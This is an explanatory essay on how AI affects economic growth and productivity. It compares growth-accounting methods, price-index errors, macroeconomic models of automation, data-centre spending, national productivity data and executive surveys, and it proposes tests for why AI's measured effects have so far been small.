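Computers are the closest precedent for AI. American labour productivity growth rose by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) attributed about two thirds of the increase to information technology. Its method separates three kinds of gain: companies that make computers and chips become more efficient, other companies invest in more computing equipment per worker, and those companies may also find better ways to use it.

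Hypothetical numbers illustrate how the method applies to AI. If the companies that make AI produce 1 percent of GDP and become 30 percent more efficient in a year, they add 0.3 percentage points to growth. If income from AI equipment and software is 2 percent of national income and their quantity grows 40 percentage points faster than hours worked, investment adds 0.8 points. Gains from better ways of using AI appear in the TFP of all other industries, mixed with gains from all other causes.

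Companies have to spend money to get the investment gain, and the gain shrinks when they stop increasing their spending. It also depends on how fast equipment gets cheaper. Dale Jorgenson, an economist at Harvard, traced the 1990s acceleration to chip prices, which began to fall faster around 1995 as the industry moved from a three-year to a two-year product cycle.

The slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) show that information technology's share of value added stayed between roughly 3 and 4.5 percent from 1985 to 2025, because falling prices offset the enormous growth in quantity. With a constant 4 percent share, even a 100-million-fold gain in computing would only double output. That probably overstates computing's contribution, since a computer's usefulness doesn't grow in proportion to its number of transistors.

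American companies made many of the chips behind the 1990s boom, but the AI hardware used in the United States today comes mostly from abroad. Efficiency gains in making that hardware appear in the national accounts of countries such as Taiwan, and Americans benefit only if the price of the equipment falls.

### What a wrong price index does to real output

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing sales by a price index, so an index that understates a price fall also understates growth in quantity. Suppose spending on AI services triples in a year. Measured quantity then grows 3.2-fold with Zhu's matched-model index, 5-fold with the main hedonic index, and 39-fold if prices fell 13-fold, as in the fixed-score studies. Zhu notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics prices software in its consumer price index with matched models and no hedonic adjustment.

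The effect of this error on GDP depends on who buys the service. If sales to households and foreigners equal 0.2 percent of GDP, switching from the matched-model to the hedonic index raises measured GDP growth by 0.2 percent × 0.44, or about 0.09 percentage points. If a bank buys the service as an input, the error cancels out in total GDP because it understates both the AI company's real output and the quantity of inputs the bank used. The bank then looks more productive than it is, because a gain made by the AI company is attributed to it.

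If the price index for imported chips is too high, it understates investment and imports equally, so GDP is unchanged. But it also understates the capital stock, so growth accounting attributes to TFP some growth that came from equipment.

A price index can also record a quality improvement as inflation. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because sellers have added AI features. If those features are worth the extra money, the quality-adjusted price has not risen, and real software output is higher than the statistics show.

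### Why the models disagree

Daron Acemoglu applied Hulten's theorem in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI would affect about 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks within ten years and make them about 14.4 percent cheaper. Multiplying the two gives a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over the decade. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) contrasts this estimate with Briggs and Kodnani's forecast that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth.

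Much of the gap comes from the two numbers Acemoglu multiplied, the share of tasks AI affects and the cost savings on those tasks. Aghion and Bunel (2024) questioned some of his choices and estimated about 0.7 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, roughly ten times his estimate. If AI affected 20 percent of tasks and saved 35 percent of their cost, the same multiplication would give 7 percent over a decade. Acemoglu took his cost savings from experiments with early chatbots, which could do far less than current agents. His calculation also leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of research.

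Jones and Tonetti include that effect. In their model, people or machines can do each task, and producers switch to machines when they become cheaper. Machines can fully replace people within a task, but σ between tasks is only 0.3, so plenty of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. The gain from automating a task comes after the switch, because people and machines cost the same at that point and machines then improve faster. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950, American businesses would have lost at least 87 percent of their later TFP growth.

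The historical data behind these estimates are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how many tasks firms had automated, a step they call heroic. For private business, they find that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, this minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Their simulation of the future assumes that the 3.6-point gap continues. More output funds more research, which improves machines and leads to more automation. Growth rises from about 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. A second version assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, a gap of 9.5 points. Growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030, and income becomes infinite around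 2060, which means that the model stops being a useful guide.

*GATE* starts with computing power instead of past automation. Training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and inference compute determines how many "digital workers" are available to do them. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest in chips, research and other capital to maximise the value of present and future consumption, so investment can surge when AI becomes valuable. Jones and Tonetti instead fix investment at 20 percent of output. In *GATE*, higher output also pays for more AI, which automates more tasks.

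*GATE* produces different scenarios depending on the user's assumptions. Users can set how well AI substitutes for people, how much compute full automation requires, how costly rapid investment is, and whether displaced workers move to other tasks or leave the workforce. The planner's foresight probably makes investment respond faster than it would in real markets, although an optional setting adds uncertainty. The model also omits all productivity growth unrelated to AI, which makes growth slower in its scenarios.

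| Model | What AI automates | Substitution between tasks | Effect on research | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% of tasks, with 14.4% savings | Not needed for small gains | None | TFP 0.66% higher after ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | Same approach, more favourable inputs | Not needed for small gains | None | TFP growth 0.7 points higher a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, past pace | More tasks as machines improve | σ = 0.3 | Included | Income 13% above trend in 2060 |
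| Jones and Tonetti, computer pace | The same, with faster machines | σ = 0.3 | Included | Growth above 6% by 2030 |
| *GATE* | Tasks within reach of available compute | Set by the user | Included for chips and algorithms | Depends on the scenario |

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to weak links. But both versions of Jones and Tonetti's simulation use the same σ and produce vastly different results. A low σ therefore doesn't guarantee slow growth, because bottlenecks can disappear if machines learn the remaining tasks quickly. The pace of automation matters at least as much as σ, and it is the number that historical data measure worst.

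### What data centres have added to GDP

AI has so far affected the American economy mainly through spending on data centres. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model, FRB/US, to estimate how the economy would have differed without the AI boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Rising share prices, which encourage people to spend more, brought the total increase in GDP to about 0.6 percent.

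Imports explain most of the difference between the spending and the gain. When a company buys $100 million of Taiwanese servers, statisticians add that amount to American investment, then subtract it as an import when they calculate GDP. Furman assumed that imports account for 75 percent of the additional spending, which leaves about 0.3 percent of GDP for American producers. Trade data suggest that the import share could be higher.

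An earlier, widely quoted calculation by Furman makes the boom look much more important for GDP than it was, because it excludes investment in data centres and information technology but not the matching imports. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported his finding that the economy would barely have grown in early 2025 without that investment.

The boom also competes with other investment. The Federal Reserve considers the economy to be at full employment, so extra demand leads to higher interest rates, which discourage building elsewhere. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8 to 16.1 percent of GDP since 2023–24, although AI may not be the only cause.

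In *What If?*, Furman warns that FRB/US tends to show small responses, partly because economists estimated its equations from calm periods. The simulation also leaves out any productivity gain from AI. Furman sees signs of one but calls them "debatable and not large".

### National productivity data

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew by 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to revised figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in that quarter alone, the fastest since 2020. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019.

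This improvement is poor evidence that AI has had an effect, because much of it came too early. Carollo and colleagues conclude that its causes probably predate the spread of generative AI. Real output grew by 2.6 percent over the latest year, well below the 4.2 percent growth at the start of Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation.

Output per hour can also rise because companies work their staff and machines harder. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of TFP from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes this effect. This measure grew by only 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5 percent. That suggests better ways of using AI added little to productivity, but investment could still have raised it, because growth accounting counts investment as capital rather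 than TFP.

A small effect is hard to detect in national accounts. The bureau's first estimate of the latest yearly growth, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*, was 0.3 points too low. Acemoglu estimates that AI would add less than 0.1 points a year. The accounts also have no separate line for AI, so Highfill and Samuels (2026) tried to detect its effect indirectly from industry data in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. In their main model, AI is associated with higher productivity, but the result is less robust when they assume AI became widespread at a different time.

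### What companies report

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69 percent of companies used AI, but 89 percent of executives reported no effect from it on sales per employee over the previous three years. The average reported gain was 0.29 percent, or about 0.1 percent a year.

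The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If everyone used it that much, and each 1.5 hours replaced 2.25 hours of unaided work, they would save only about 2 percent of a 40-hour week.

They expected AI to have a larger effect over the next three years, raising productivity by an average of 1.4 percent overall and 2.3 percent in the United States. They also expected it to reduce employment by 0.7 percent. Executives in these surveys have been good at predicting their own companies' sales a year ahead, but they have no comparable record of predicting the effects of a new technology over three years.

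The averages also depend on how Yotzov and colleagues converted answers into numbers. Executives chose from five categories, and every gain above 5 percent counted as 7.5 percent. About 12 percent of executives expected a gain that large. If those executives actually expected 15 percent on average, the overall expected gain would be 2.3 percent instead of 1.4.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues found more optimism when they surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). Their later summary, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), reports that executives see positive effects, but that measured gains are smaller than perceived ones. Developers in METR's 2025 trial also overestimated AI's benefits. However, the executives thought the gains came mainly from new products and higher demand, which may take longer to appear in sales than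 a cut in costs would.

### Testing the explanations for small effects

Economists have several explanations for why rapid progress in AI has had such a small measured effect. The explanations predict different patterns, so better data could help distinguish between them. A Federal Reserve (2026) note proposes indicators of whether AI's effects are spreading from investment to jobs and productivity.

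Imports can explain why the building boom added little to GDP, but not why companies report small productivity gains. One test of whether imports are the main reason for the small GDP effect is whether output in the countries that supply the equipment rises with American data-centre spending. Furman's estimate should also change roughly in line with the assumed import share.

Errors in measuring AI prices probably hide only a small part of the gain. If sales of AI services to households and foreigners are 0.2 percent of GDP, the price index would have to miss a roughly 150-fold yearly fall in their price to understate growth by one percentage point. Statisticians can check this by recalculating output with quality-adjusted prices. Errors in measuring what people produce with AI could matter more. For example, statisticians could miss an improvement in legal advice if the fee stays the same.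 If these errors do matter more, measured gains should be larger in industries whose output is easy to count than in industries that use AI as heavily but whose output quality is hard to measure. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adds that medical research with AI could bring longer, healthier lives, a benefit largely left out of output figures.

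Delays have a strong historical precedent in the switch to electric factories, which the economic historian Paul David called "a long-delayed and far from automatic business" (quoted in Rinehart's 2026 testimony to the US Senate). Factories gained most after they rearranged their machines around separate electric motors. Companies may likewise need to reorganise before they gain much from AI, and the time they spend doing so temporarily lowers measured productivity.

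If delays are the main reason, a company's gains should grow with the time since it adopted AI, even if it keeps using the same model. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their surveys twice a year, which could show whether this happens. Comparing users with non-users isn't enough, because companies that were already more productive are more likely to use AI. A better test would be to introduce AI at different times in otherwise similar offices, preferably in random order.

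If bottlenecks are the main reason, waiting won't help much. Better models would speed up the tasks they already do, but work would pile up at the remaining tasks and pay for those would rise. Cunningham and colleagues describe narrow progress, mostly in research on algorithms, that would have this effect. Companies could look for bottlenecks by timing whole projects as well as the tasks within them.

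It will take a long time to tell from GDP whether the last bottlenecks to automation are permanent. Jones and Tonetti simulate one future in which machines eventually do every task and another in which people must always do 3 percent of them. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth in the two futures is indistinguishable for 75 years.
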